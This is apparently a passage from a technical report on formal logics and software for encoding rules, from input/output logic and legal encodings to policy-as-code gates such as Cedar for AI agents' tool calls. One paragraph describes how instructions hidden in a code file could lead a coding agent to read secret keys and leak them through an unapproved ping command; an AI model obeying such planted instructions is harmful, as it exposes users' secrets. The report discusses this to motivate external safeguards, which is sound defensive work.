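Cn(*A*) is the set of everything that follows from the facts *A* in classical logic. *G*(Cn(*A*)) contains the output of each pair whose condition is in that set. Applying Cn again adds everything that follows from those outputs.

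Suppose an answer about pharmacy opening hours states no dose, so *A* contains only not-*d*. Cn(*A*) contains not-*d* and ⊤, which follows from anything, but it doesn't contain *d*. R1 and R3 therefore apply, but R2 doesn't. The output is not-*d*, not-*w* and their consequences, so the answer must state no dose and carry no warning. Not-*d* was also in the input, but it is in the output only because of R1.

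Suppose the program's only input is that an answer carries a warning, because nobody has yet checked the answer for a dose. Neither *d* nor not-*d* follows from *w*, so only R1 applies, and the output is not-*d* and its consequences. The warning is neither required nor forbidden, which seems right because its status under R2 and R3 depends on whether there is a dose.

If the known fact is *d*, then R1 and R2 apply, and the output is not-*d* and *w*. The assistant stated a dose, but this doesn't make stating one required. Inputs describe what happened and outputs describe what the policy requires, so an input is also an output only if a rule makes it one. An auditor can find breaches by looking for facts that contradict the output. For an ordinary user, this method gives the same verdicts as the audit table in the first section. For example, an answer with a dose and no warning violates both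 not-*d* and *w*.

KD also keeps facts and obligations separate, since *d* and O(not-*d*) can both be true. The if-then formulas of ordinary logic don't separate them. "If there is a dose, there is a warning" is equivalent to "if there is no warning, there is no dose", so a solver that treats R2 as such a formula will infer from a missing warning that the answer states no dose. A pair doesn't allow this inference. *The Input/Output Logic Framework* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) gives an example in which *x* is an output for *a*, but not-*a* is not an output for not-*x*.

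### Deriving new rules from old ones

A program can also work on the pairs directly and derive new pairs from those in the policy. Makinson and van der Torre use six derivation rules:

- SI (strengthening the input): from (*a*, *x*) to (*b*, *x*), if *b* entails *a*.
- AND (conjoining outputs): from (*a*, *x*) and (*a*, *y*) to (*a*, *x* and *y*).
- WO (weakening the output): from (*a*, *x*) to (*a*, *y*), if *x* entails *y*.
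- OR (disjoining inputs): from (*a*, *x*) and (*b*, *x*) to (*a* or *b*, *x*).
- CT (cumulative transitivity): from (*a*, *x*) and (*a* and *x*, *y*) to (*a*, *y*).
- ID (identity): (*a*, *a*), from no premises.

The first three give exactly the obligations of out1, provided that the trivial pair (⊤, ⊤) is available as a starting point. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, list the four systems that result from adding OR, CT or both:

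| System | Derivation rules | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | SI, AND, WO | Apply rules to the known facts |
| out2, basic | SI, AND, WO, OR | Also reason by cases |
| out3, reusable | SI, AND, WO, CT | Also feed outputs back in as inputs |
| out4, basic reusable | SI, AND, WO, OR, CT | Both |

Each of these derivation rules affects how someone has to write a policy. Under SI, a rule continues to apply when more facts come in, so R2 still requires a warning if the answer is also in French, as it should. But SI also derives (*v*, not-*d*) from R1, so the assistant may not tell a verified clinician a dose. A builder who reads R4 as an exception has to change R1's condition from ⊤ to not-*v*. Exceptions therefore go inside the rule, as in Amazon's product. Makinson and van der Torre considered dropping SI because it also causes trouble when someone has broken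 a rule, but they thought dropping it was too heavy-handed.

WO is the principle that Dowell calls Inheritance, so Ross's letter is a problem here as well. Taking truth values away from rules doesn't help, because the outer Cn in the definition of out1 still adds every weaker obligation. Parent and van der Torre's *Sing and Dance!* extends Stolpe's earlier work on systems without WO, in which a program may replace an output only with an equivalent one. In these systems, a requirement to state a dose and add a warning no longer yields a requirement to state a dose, which suits a company that wants the two together or not at all. The drawback is that a requirement to add a warning and a link no longer yields a requirement to add a warning.

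OR is useful when the facts are incomplete. Suppose the company requires a warning on answers about tablets and also on answers about injections, and a classifier reports only that an answer is about one or the other. Neither condition follows from that report, so out1 produces no obligation from these rules. With OR, the program can derive the obligation to warn, because a warning is required in either case. If the rules instead require different things, such as a link to a leaflet for tablets and a referral to a nurse for injections, the program can weaken each output to "a link or a referral" and then apply OR, which gives an obligation that appears in neither rule.

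CT lets one rule trigger another. Parent and van der Torre argue that normative systems need some form of transitivity because their parts supply input to one another. Their example is a penal law that puts grand larceny on a person's criminal record and an administrative law that requires a clean record for public office. Deriving the bar on office from the larceny requires chaining the two laws.

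CT can also derive too much. Parent and van der Torre borrow an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which you ought to exercise hard every day and, if you do, you ought to eat heartily. CT yields an obligation to eat heartily even for someone who doesn't exercise. They replace CT with a rule that derives only the joint obligation to exercise hard *and* eat heartily. Because their system also lacks WO, it can't then derive the obligation to eat heartily on its own.

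R1 and R3 have the same form as Broome's example. The assistant ought to state no dose and, if it states none, it ought to add no warning. CT derives (⊤, not-*w*), a ban on warnings in every answer, including the answers for which R2 requires one. The effects on the medicines policy are large:

| Known fact | Output of out1 and out2 | Output of out3 and out4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No dose | No dose, no warning |
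| No dose | No dose, no warning | No dose, no warning |
| Warning | No dose | Every formula |
| Dose | No dose, warning | Every formula |

The third row is the most surprising, because a warning on its own needn't break any rule. Reusable output starts from *w* and gets not-*d* from R1. It adds not-*d* to the input, which triggers R3 and gives not-*w*. The input now contains both *w* and not-*w*, so every formula follows from it, including *d*, which triggers R2. Together, the three rules produce both *w* and not-*w*, so every formula follows from the output too. If an answer contained a warning and nobody had checked the answer for a dose, a checker that used out3 would report that everything is obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre later added consistency constraints to prevent results like this.

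Combining OR with CT has another odd effect, which van der Torre and Hansen call "ghostly contraposition". Suppose an answer to a verified clinician must cite a source, and an answer to anyone else must recommend a pharmacist. The program's input includes the fact that an answer recommends no pharmacist, but not who the user was. Out4 then produces an obligation to cite a source. This conclusion is justified only if the assistant obeyed the rule about pharmacists, since the user must then have been a clinician. But the assistant may have broken that rule with a user who wasn't a clinician. Van der Torre and Hansen conclude that we apparently have to choose between reasoning by cases and reusing outputs.

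### When pairs turn back into if-then statements

None of the four systems includes ID, which adds the pair (*a*, *a*) for every *a*. With ID, every input is also an output, a property that Makinson and van der Torre call throughput. Throughput is a mistake for obligations. If an answer stated a dose, ID would require stating it, while R1 would still require the opposite. Throughput is harmless for a rule about what counts as what. If a match in the public register makes someone count as a verified clinician, a program can sensibly return a description of the user that includes both the match and the status.

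Adding both ID and OR to the rules of out1 makes the generator equivalent to a set of ordinary if-then statements. If m(*G*) is the set of formulas "if *a* then *x*" for all the pairs (*a*, *x*) in *G*, then Makinson and van der Torre's result is:

out2⁺(*G*, *A*) = out4⁺(*G*, *A*) = Cn(m(*G*) ∪ *A*)

The plus sign indicates throughput, and the right-hand side is just what follows in classical logic from the if-then statements and the facts.

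The main part of the proof starts with any pair (*a*, *x*). An ordinary "if *a* then *x*" is true whenever *x* is true, so WO derives (*a*, if *a* then *x*). It is also true whenever *a* is false, so WO derives (not-*a*, if *a* then *x*) from (not-*a*, not-*a*), which ID supplies. OR combines the two results into (*a* or not-*a*, if *a* then *x*). The condition of this pair always holds, so the if-then statement is an output for every input. ID adds the facts themselves, and AND and WO add whatever follows from the facts and the if-then statements together. There are no other outputs, because all six derivation rules are valid in classical logic when each pair is read as an if-then statement. CT is one of the six, so feeding outputs back in adds nothing, and out2⁺ and out4⁺ are the same system.

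For the medicines policy, the if-then statements are "there is no dose", "if there is a dose, there is a warning" and "if there is no dose, there is no warning". The first is the unconditional assertion that made Amazon's solver treat every answer with a dose as impossible. Steen (2026), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, makes the same comparison with a rule against killing. If someone kills, the generator still outputs only the obligation not to kill, but the corresponding statement, "nobody kills", contradicts the fact that someone did, and every statement follows from that contradiction.

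Of the systems described here, only out2⁺ (which is also out4⁺) matches the if-then statements for every policy and every input. The other systems with throughput, out1⁺ and out3⁺, return the facts along with the usual outputs but can't reason by cases. For a particular policy, a weaker system may also match the if-then statements. On all four inputs in the table, out3 and out4 give the classical result even without throughput. Writing rules as pairs therefore offers little protection by itself, and in this example the protection comes from not reusing outputs as inputs.

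A lemma that Steen takes from Makinson and van der Torre helps to explain this. Given some facts, out4 produces the same output as out2 does when all the if-then statements in m(*G*) are added to those facts. Adding these statements amounts to assuming that everyone has obeyed every rule. This is a natural assumption for someone planning a fully compliant answer, but a poor one for an auditor, whose job is to find out whether the assistant obeyed.

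The collapse theorem concerns only bare if-then statements, and the true/false approach has better encodings than those. Steen reports that researchers have translated out2 and out4 into the modal logics K and KT. K is KD without axiom D. KT adds to K the axiom that whatever is necessary is true. If we read "necessary" as "obligatory", this axiom means that every obligation is met, which out4 assumes. So an engineer who wants the results of out2 can get them from a logic in which statements about obligations are true or false. The choice between the two approaches then depends more on convenience and on how one interprets the formulas than on which obligations the program reports.

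### Software for computing outputs

The derivation rules are a poor basis for a program because SI and WO can produce infinitely many new pairs, most of them useless. Steen's *Goal-Directed Decision Procedures for Input/Output Logics* gives a procedure for each of the four systems for deciding whether a proposed obligation follows from the norms and the facts. For out1, the procedure keeps the pairs whose conditions follow from the facts, then tests whether the proposed obligation follows from their outputs. An existing prover for classical logic can carry out both steps. Steen also built a version that runs in a web browser, mainly for teaching.

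The published procedure for out2 can miss obligations. In the example about tablets and injections, an answer about one or the other must carry a link or a referral. The procedure keeps a pair only if its whole output is due in every case. The link isn't due if the answer is about an injection, and the referral isn't due if it is about a tablet, so the procedure discards both pairs and wrongly returns that "a link or a referral" is not obligatory. This example is a counterexample to the paper's claimed proof that the procedure finds every obligation. The procedure for out4 contains the same step and fails in the same way.

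Steen's later method handles the example correctly and can also work out which obligations hold in a given situation. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs this ability, because an agent that can only check guessed obligations may miss an important one. The full output is infinite, since if it contains *w*, it also contains "*w* or *p*" for every *p*. The program therefore returns a basis, a finite set of formulas from which the rest of the output follows.

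The method relies on a SAT solver, which works like an SMT solver but handles only propositional formulas. To find out whether a rule applies, the program adds the denial of the rule's condition to the facts and looks for a contradiction, as in the test for Amazon's VALID verdict. The amount of work depends on the system:

| System | Method | SAT problems in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| out1 | Test each rule's condition against the facts | One per rule |
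| out3 | Add the outputs to the facts and repeat until no new rule applies | Proportional to the square of the number of rules |
| out2 | Find the smallest groups of rules in which at least one condition must hold | Exponential in the number of rules |
| out4 | Add the if-then statements to the facts, then proceed as for out2 | Exponential in the number of rules |

Steen implemented all four in an open-source program called *rio*. In its input format, R1 to R3 and the answer about opening hours look like this:

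```
tff(semantics, logic, $$iol == [ $$operator == $$out1 ] ).
tff(r1, axiom, {$$norm} @ ($true, ~dose) ).
tff(r2, axiom, {$$norm} @ (dose, warning) ).
tff(r3, axiom, {$$norm} @ (~dose, ~warning) ).
tff(fact, hypothesis, ~dose ).
```

The format labels the rules as axioms, but the program treats each one as a pair, so R1 doesn't rule out an answer with a dose. The basis here is `~dose` and `~warning`, where the tilde means "not". Changing `$$out1` to `$$out3` switches to reusable output, so a policy writer can easily compare the systems on the same cases.

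Steen gives no running times. He leaves a thorough evaluation to future work because no comparable program exists and there are only a few small benchmarks. His largest example, a legal dispute between Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the Court of Justice of the European Union, has nine norms. Some of these norms conflict, so out3 returns only "false", from which everything follows. Steen has to add consistency constraints to get a useful answer.

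Deciding whether one given obligation is in the output is coNP-complete for all four systems, as is deciding whether a formula follows from others in classical propositional logic. Doing without truth values for rules therefore doesn't put the yes-or-no question in a harder class. This complexity doesn't matter for a policy the size of R1 to R3. A more immediate limit is that *rio* accepts only propositional formulas. It can't compare an employee's tenure with a threshold of 12 months, as Amazon's solver can, unless someone works out the comparison beforehand. Steen plans to move to SMT solvers, partly to deal with knowledge bases such as an existing encoding of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

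### Truth at the level of outputs

One might object that this approach only moves truth up a level. The pair (*d*, *w*) may be neither true nor false, but "*w* is in the output of *G* for the input *d*" is true. Anyone who uses the generator to answer questions will rely on such statements, which seem to be the norm-propositions that other deontic logics already deal with. *Deontic Logic*, which van der Torre himself co-wrote, classes input/output logic among the logics of norm-propositions.

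Van der Torre and Hansen say the output can be understood either as norms, as when a judge applies a general rule to a case and issues an order, or as statements about what is obligatory, like those a legal adviser makes. For the judge's role, they quote the legal maxim "Da mihi factum, dabo tibi ius" ("Give me the facts and I will give you the law"). A program that blocks a draft because *G* yields not-*d* resembles the judge, and one that tells an employee what the policy requires resembles the adviser. Both programs may run the same calculation, but only the adviser's output is true or false.

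A defender of input/output logic can accept all of this, because Jørgensen's dilemma is about norms, not statements that describe them. A statement about the output of *G* is true or false depending on which pairs *G* contains and how the chosen operation works. Parent and van der Torre describe this as explaining the truths of deontic logic by a given set of norms instead of a set of ideal worlds. A checker needs such statements to be true or false, since otherwise nobody could say that Steen's earlier procedure gave a wrong answer about the link and the referral.

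The approach also avoids part of the difficulty that Alchourrón and Bulygin raised about conflicting norms. If the legal team adds (⊤, *w*) and the design team adds (⊤, not-*w*), then "*w* is in the output" and "not-*w* is in the output" are both true, and they don't contradict each other as O*w* and O(not-*w*) do in KD. But AND and WO then put every formula in the output, so the obligations are useless to anyone trying to comply, even though the description of the policy remains consistent.

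The objection is harder to answer when it concerns the derivation rules. The pairs have no truth to preserve, so SI, WO and CT need some other justification. Proofs that the rules match the definitions of out1 to out4 don't justify them, because the definitions could fail to capture what a company meant by its policy. Van der Torre and Hansen list choosing the correct output operation as a problem for the approach. A company can treat this as another policy decision and specify whether rules may chain and whether the checker may reason by cases. It can also test that decision on particular answers, such as one that carries a warning and nobody has yet checked for a dose.

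## How computer encodings of law treat rules

People tried to turn legislation into formal rules long before companies had AI policies to check. In 1957, the legal scholar Layman Allen argued that symbolic logic could help lawyers draft documents. Since the 1980s, researchers have encoded large parts of statutes and run them on computers. Some of these encodings treat legal rules as true or false, some treat them as generators, and one of the largest does both.

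### The British Nationality Act as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into the logic behind the programming language Prolog. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without legal help. She produced about 500 rules, and the group ran about 150 of them on the small computers of the time.

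Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. In Prolog notation, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", the Act's first rule looks roughly like this:

```
citizen(X, Date, section_1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
    qualifying_parent(X, Date).
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion. It looks for a rule or fact that settles each condition and prompts the user for whatever it can't derive, such as Peter's place of birth. The user can ask why the program needs a piece of information and how it reached its answer.

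Under the British Nationality Act, a person born in the UK to a qualifying parent "shall be a British citizen". This rule is constitutive, since being born in those circumstances counts as acquiring citizenship. It imposes no duty on anyone, although "shall" often does. Sergot and colleagues' program can therefore treat the rule as a definition, and "Peter is a British citizen" is true or false like any other statement. They chose the Act because it was controversial and fairly self-contained, and because no court had yet interpreted it. The parts they left out dealt mostly with amendments to other laws, repeals, offences and ministerial discretion, so the program largely avoided rules about what people must or must not do.

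For the medicines policy, its success is good news about the definition that R4 lacks:

```
verified_clinician(U) :-
    licence_number(U, N), in_register(N), not suspended(N).
```

R1 is harder to write because this logic has no symbol for obligation. A programmer can instead use the breach flag again, defining a breach of R1 as an answer that states a dose to someone who is not a verified clinician. Prolog treats "not P" as holding whenever every attempt to show P fails, a method called negation as failure. An answer then counts as free of breaches unless some rule shows otherwise, so the programmer doesn't have to add the converse rules that Amazon's solver needs. But Prolog supplies the converse of every rule, even if the rule's author didn't intend it.

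### Difficulties with the Act

Negation as failure suited most of the Act's exceptions. One section makes certain people citizens on the day the Act takes effect, and the next subsection excludes some of them. If the program can't prove that a person is excluded, it treats them as not excluded.

The rule on abandoned babies was much more awkward to encode. A newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation includes the condition "not (the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent)". Suppose both negations mean "can't be shown" and nobody knows who the parents are. The program can't show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. The condition then fails and the baby isn't a citizen, the opposite of the Act's intended result. The inner "not" has to mean that somebody has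 established that the parents don't qualify. Prolog had no such negation, so the program asked the user for the negative facts, which Sergot and colleagues considered workable but not entirely satisfactory. They also noticed that the Act doesn't specify what happens if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies.

Other phrases made the program longer. The Act refers to people who would have become citizens "but for" having died. The drafters wanted this phrase to keep the text short, but the group wrote a second set of rules for the dead to encode it. The group left vague conditions in the program's output, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

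Later sections also kept forcing changes to earlier rules. One section depends on which subsection made someone a citizen, so every conclusion had to record its section. Another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, so "parent" needed a date, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. With hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a change was easy. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error. There is no way to prove that a specification captures the law, as a programmer can prove that a program meets its specification.

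### Rules that give way to other rules

The nationality program handles an exception by adding a "not" condition to the general rule. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and others developed, keeps the two apart and uses a priority to decide between them. It also has symbols for obligation, prohibition and permission. Its rules come in these kinds:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. "An answer that states a maximum dose states a dose" could be one.
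- A defeasible rule establishes its conclusion unless another rule prevents it.
- A defeater can prevent a conclusion but can't establish one.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, write defeasible rules with a double arrow, [O] for obligation and [P] for permission. In that notation, R1 and R4 become:

- R1: ⇒ [O] not-*d*
- R4: *v* ⇒ [P] *d*
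- R4 > R1

The last line gives R4 priority. To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. For every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, the program must also either show that the rule's conditions don't hold or find an applicable rule that outranks it.

For an ordinary user, *v* is not among the facts. R1 has no conditions, so it supports the obligation to state no dose. R4 supports the opposite, but its condition isn't met, so the program discards it and proves the obligation. For a verified clinician, R4 applies and no rule outranks it, so the program can't prove the obligation. It can prove the permission, because the only opposing rule is R1, which R4 outranks. Without that priority, each rule would block the other, and the program could prove neither conclusion.

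The company could also write R4 as a defeater. R1 would then no longer bind the assistant when it talks to clinicians, but the program couldn't conclude that the policy *permits* the assistant to state a dose.

This logic fits the way people write rules. For example, the Australian telecommunications code that Horner and colleagues encode has one rule against closing a customer's complaint and others that allow it in certain cases, such as when the customer consents. The prohibition doesn't need to list the exceptions. Similarly, the company can add an exception for emergencies by writing a new rule and a new priority, without changing R1. In Amazon's product, someone has to rewrite R1 to add the exception.

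Some versions of the logic can also chain an obligation to whatever makes up for violating it, using an operator, ⊗, that Governatori and Antonino Rotolo introduced. The chain "[O] not-*d* ⊗ *w*" would mean that the assistant must state no dose and, if it states one anyway, must add a warning. Combining R1 and R2 in this way changes the policy, because when R4 defeats R1 for a clinician, the whole chain stops applying, including the warning that R2 requires for clinicians too.

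The other change is to what counts as a violation. Robaldo and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge*, encoded a contract under which a licensee who publishes test results without approval must remove them. Their programs report a prohibited act as a violation only if nothing has compensated for it. That makes sense for results that the licensee has taken down. But if an auditor applied the same rule to the medicines policy, a dose that came with a warning would never be reported, although the company wanted no dose at all. Keeping R2 as a separate rule, *d* ⇒ [O] *w*, is safer.

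On the question of truth, defeasible deontic logic belongs with the logics that generate obligations from an explicit set of norms. *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, by Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, groups it with input/output logic for this reason. A priority such as R4 > R1 fits this view well, since it ranks two rules, neither of which has to be true.

The main drawback of encoding law is the labour it takes. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large encoding projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day and that burnout is a serious concern. They therefore test whether language models can translate law into code.

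### What LegalRuleML leaves open

Different reasoning programs need rules in different formats. LegalRuleML, a standard from the industry consortium OASIS since 2021, gives them a common one. It is a set of XML tags for the logical content of legal rules. R2 would look roughly like this:

```
<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="R2">
  <ruleml:Rule closure="universal">
    <ruleml:if>
      <ruleml:Atom>
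        <ruleml:Rel iri="statesDose"/><ruleml:Var>x</ruleml:Var>
      </ruleml:Atom>
    </ruleml:if>
    <ruleml:then>
      <lrml:Obligation>
        <ruleml:Atom>
          <ruleml:Rel iri="hasWarning"/><ruleml:Var>x</ruleml:Var>
        </ruleml:Atom>
      </lrml:Obligation>
    </ruleml:then>
  </ruleml:Rule>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

Other tags record that one rule overrides another or that authorities disagree about how to read a provision. The file can also link each rule to the paragraph it comes from, which helps when the law changes.

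Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) point out in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* that the standard prescribes no formal semantics. It doesn't specify what follows from the rules, so someone has to translate a file into the language of a particular reasoner before it yields any conclusions. A file with R1 to R3, for example, doesn't determine whether outputs may serve as new inputs. One reasoner could treat it as out1 does and another as out3 does. For an answer that states a dose, the first would require a warning, while the second would make everything obligatory. Two companies could exchange the file without error and still disagree about what the policy requires.

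### Events, times and the GDPR

The DAPRECO knowledge base, which covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was the largest collection of LegalRuleML rules freely available online when its makers published it in 2020. Its rules are written in reified input/output logic, a version of the generator approach for real legislation.

To reify something is to treat it as an object that one can name and describe. The letter *d* doesn't say which answer states a dose, to whom or when. In the reified version, the act of stating the dose is itself an object, *e*, and other formulas can describe *e*. A special predicate, RexistAtTime, says that an event really exists at a given time. If someone wants to fly but can't, the wanting exists and the flying doesn't, though a formula can mention both. R2 might become:

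∀*e*∀*t* ( ∃*u* [RexistAtTime(*e*, *t*) ∧ tellDose′(*e*, assistant, *u*)], ∃*k* [RexistAtTime(*k*, *t*) ∧ attachWarning′(*k*, assistant, *e*)] ) ∈ O

The pair requires that if *e* is an event at time *t* in which the assistant tells a user a dose, there must be an event *k* at *t* in which it attaches a warning to *e*. So the warning has to belong to that answer, and one elsewhere in the log doesn't count.

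"∈ O" means that the pair is in the set of obligations. Permissions are in a second set, P, and constitutive rules are in a third, C. The rules in C run first and produce legal facts, which then trigger the rules in O and P. One GDPR obligation is that any processing of personal data must be lawful. A rule in C makes processing lawful if the person has consented, unless an exception holds. Another rule creates the exception when the person is below the age of consent, and a third makes the processing lawful in that case if a parent consents. The exceptions rely on negation as failure, as in the nationality program.

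The approach therefore resolves Jørgensen's dilemma differently for different rules. The pairs in O and P are neither true nor false, while those in C behave as ordinary if-then statements. This matches the distinction between rules that regulate conduct and rules that define terms, but it conflicts with Pigozzi and van der Torre's argument that legal definitions, like commands, have no truth value.

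In *The DAPRECO knowledge base*, Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020) count 966 formulas: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules. The high number of constitutive rules partly reflects the encoding method, so it doesn't show that the GDPR consists mostly of definitions. Some legal duties depend on other duties. Article 17(2), for example, applies to a company that has published personal data and is *obliged* to erase them. To express such conditions, the encoding gives every obligation and permission a companion constitutive rule, which records that someone is obliged or permitted. If each has exactly one companion, these account for 347 of the 619 constitutive rules. In this report's terms, the companion rules produce norm-propositions, so one norm can have a true statement about another as its condition.

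The builders also had to settle some questions that the previous section left to the company. Robaldo and colleagues reject OR because they consider reasoning by cases unsuitable for law. The logic uses Parent and van der Torre's replacement for CT to avoid unwanted chaining.

The formulas are hard for lawyers to read, and therefore hard for them to check. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) takes the builders' own example, a rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie must leave the room. Its translation has eight variables and a chain of special predicates. Wiles accepts that the formula is faithful but adds that "no lawyer will ever write it".

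### Checking data against the rules

A company needs software to apply DAPRECO's formulas to its records. In *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL*, Robaldo and Adebayo (2021) translate such formulas into SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. SHACL works on data in RDF, a web standard that stores facts as triples, such as "answer 17 – has user – user 5". Because RDF also treats events as objects with properties, reified formulas can be translated with little change. They demonstrated the method on a small model of data processing, with a few 13-year-olds from different countries, and not on all 966 formulas.

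SHACL has shapes, which test data, and rules, which add data. A rule can add the fact that some processing is lawful, and a shape can then test whether all processing has that property. A simple shape for R2 would be:

```
ex:R2Shape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:DoseAnswer ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:hasWarning ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

The validator uses the shape to find every answer that states a dose and check that it has at least one warning. It reports any that have none as failures. The corresponding formula made such an answer impossible for Amazon's solver, but a shape doesn't, because the validator never assumes that the data satisfy it.

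OWL, the web's standard language for defining concepts, behaves more like the solver. If an engineer writes in OWL that every dose answer has a warning, and an answer has no recorded warning, the reasoner infers that the warning exists but nobody has recorded it. Projects that use OWL for compliance avoid this by defining a class of compliant things and checking which individuals belong to it.

Robaldo and Pozzato report a finding by Anim, Robaldo and Wyner that certain norms need sums and calculations with time, which OWL and the simpler kind of SHACL rule can't express. For example, to apply a rule that the assistant may give one clinician at most ten doses a day, a checker would have to count answers and compare their dates. The remedy is to put queries in SPARQL, the query language for RDF, inside the SHACL rules.

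### Seven reasoners on one contract

*Compliance checking on first-order knowledge* compares seven programs on the licence contract mentioned above, which has eight norms. Three of them use answer set programming, a relative of Prolog that searches for sets of conclusions satisfying all the rules at once. Robaldo and his co-authors generated artificial cases and timed each program on an ordinary PC. These are the results for 50 cases:

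| Program | Approach | Seconds | Explains its conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo | Answer set programming | 0.051 | No |
| DLV2 | Answer set programming | 0.055 | No |
| DLV | Answer set programming with priorities | 0.097 | No |
| TopBraid | SHACL | 0.148 | No |
| SPINdle | Defeasible deontic logic | 0.187 | No |
| PROLEG | Prolog with exceptions | 1.374 | Yes |
| Arg2P | Arguments for and against each conclusion | 1,927 | Yes |

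The table understates the time SPINdle needs because it leaves out a preparation step. SPINdle accepts only propositional rules, so a separate program first had to write a copy of every rule for every case. With 200 copies of the contract's norms and ten cases, SPINdle and PROLEG each needed more than 15 seconds.

For a policy with four rules, any of the programs except Arg2P would probably be fast enough. The two programs that explain their conclusions were the slowest, which matters more if a company has to tell someone why it blocked an answer. Some programs were also easier to write rules for than others. The developers of PROLEG replaced negation as failure with an explicit "exception" statement after lawyers and law students had tried the program, and the researchers who compared the programs also found priorities easier to use. The timings don't show whether any of the encodings correctly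 represents a real law, since the researchers wrote the rules and cases themselves.

### Executable law in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still encode small parts of a law at a time. The EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products, has more than 50 articles and began to apply in September 2025. Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues (2025) modeled the Act's concepts in *DAOnt* and wrote SPARQL queries to check three of its provisions. They tried the queries on six invented contracts. In one, the owner of a smartwatch asks for his health data and the manufacturer doesn't provide them. The query searches for data holders who received such a request and didn't meet it.

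Another query is meant to find violators of Article 8(6), which says that a duty to share data doesn't extend to trade secrets. That provision only limits a duty, so nobody can violate it, just as no answer can break R4. A company that has no trade secret to protect but refuses to share data violates the duty to share. The query may still find the right companies, but its report would cite the wrong rule.

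Wiles rebuilt the core of DAPRECO's logic in the Wolfram Language, a programming language for symbolic computation, and used it to govern an imagined robot guard dog. The implementation doesn't yet work out what someone must do after breaking a rule, so it doesn't cover the relation between R1 and R2. Wiles considers tax software the field's clearest success. Its inputs are mostly numbers already in digital form, and most of the legal reasoning is arithmetic.

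Other researchers want programs to enforce the law, not just report breaches. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes a method for this and applies it to a series of provisions from DAPRECO. A rule must meet more conditions to be enforceable than to be auditable. An auditor can find that a company missed the GDPR's one-month deadline for answering a request, but a program that can only block actions can't make the company reply on time.

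## Policies as code that allows or blocks an action

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as one that cancels a booking or sends an email. A gate is a program between the agent and its tools that allows or blocks each call. This is a much smaller job than encoding a statute. The gate must decide quickly, and it must always make the same decision about the same call so that engineers can test it and find out later why it blocked something. It doesn't need a theory of what obligations are or what follows from them.

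*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a company should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, because attackers have repeatedly got around defences built into models. A separate program should check every action that could do harm, whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or the model's own aims. In one of the paper's examples, the coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through a `ping` request. The fault was in the list of allowed commands, which a company can correct without retraining the model.

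### How Cedar reaches a decision

Engineers use the name policy-as-code for rules in a language that a program evaluates on each request. Cedar is an open-source language of this type from Amazon Web Services. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, contrast it with the common practice of putting permission checks in an application's own code, where a programmer can easily drop a "not" and an auditor has to read the program to find the rules. An application that uses Cedar sends each request to a separate engine. The request has four parts:

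- the principal, who wants to act;
- the action;
- the resource, which is the thing acted on;
- the context, which holds other facts, such as the time.

The engine can also use stored facts about the principal and the resource, such as which groups a user belongs to. Each rule has an effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, and a scope, which limits the principals, actions and resources it covers. It may also have further conditions. Cedar's engine finds the rules whose scope and conditions match the request. It returns Allow if at least one of them is a `permit` and none is a `forbid`. Otherwise, including when no rule applies, it returns Deny. The order of the rules makes no difference.

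A rule can also fail to evaluate, for example because it reads an attribute that the request lacks. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores such a rule. Ignoring a `permit` is safe because it only removes one possible basis for allowing the request. But if the engine ignores a `forbid`, it may allow an action that the rule should have blocked. Cedar's validator catches most of these mistakes in advance by comparing the rules with a description of the attributes that requests can have.

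Cedar's designers also wrote a translator from Cedar to the language of SMT solvers, which can check a whole set of rules, for example whether a new version allows exactly the same requests as the old one. In one of Cutler and colleagues' examples, a to-do list application lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, but forbids interns to create any. Someone tries to merge these two rules into one, and the solver finds that the new rule denies an intern's request to see his own lists, which the old rules allowed. Cedar is simple enough that such questions are always decidable, and in the designers' tests the solver took 75 milliseconds on average. The solver can't check whether either version is what the company meant, a task that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes as an open research problem.

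A popular alternative is Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. It is based on Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog. A Rego policy can return any structured data, such as a list of reasons for a refusal, and its author chooses the default and how the rules combine. This makes Rego more flexible than Cedar, but a reader must check each policy to know whether a prohibition overrides a permission. In tests by Cutler and colleagues on three sample applications, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

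### The medicines policy in Cedar

Suppose that the assistant can give doses only by calling a tool, `showDose`, which looks up a dose and displays it. R1 and R4 then fit into a few lines:

```
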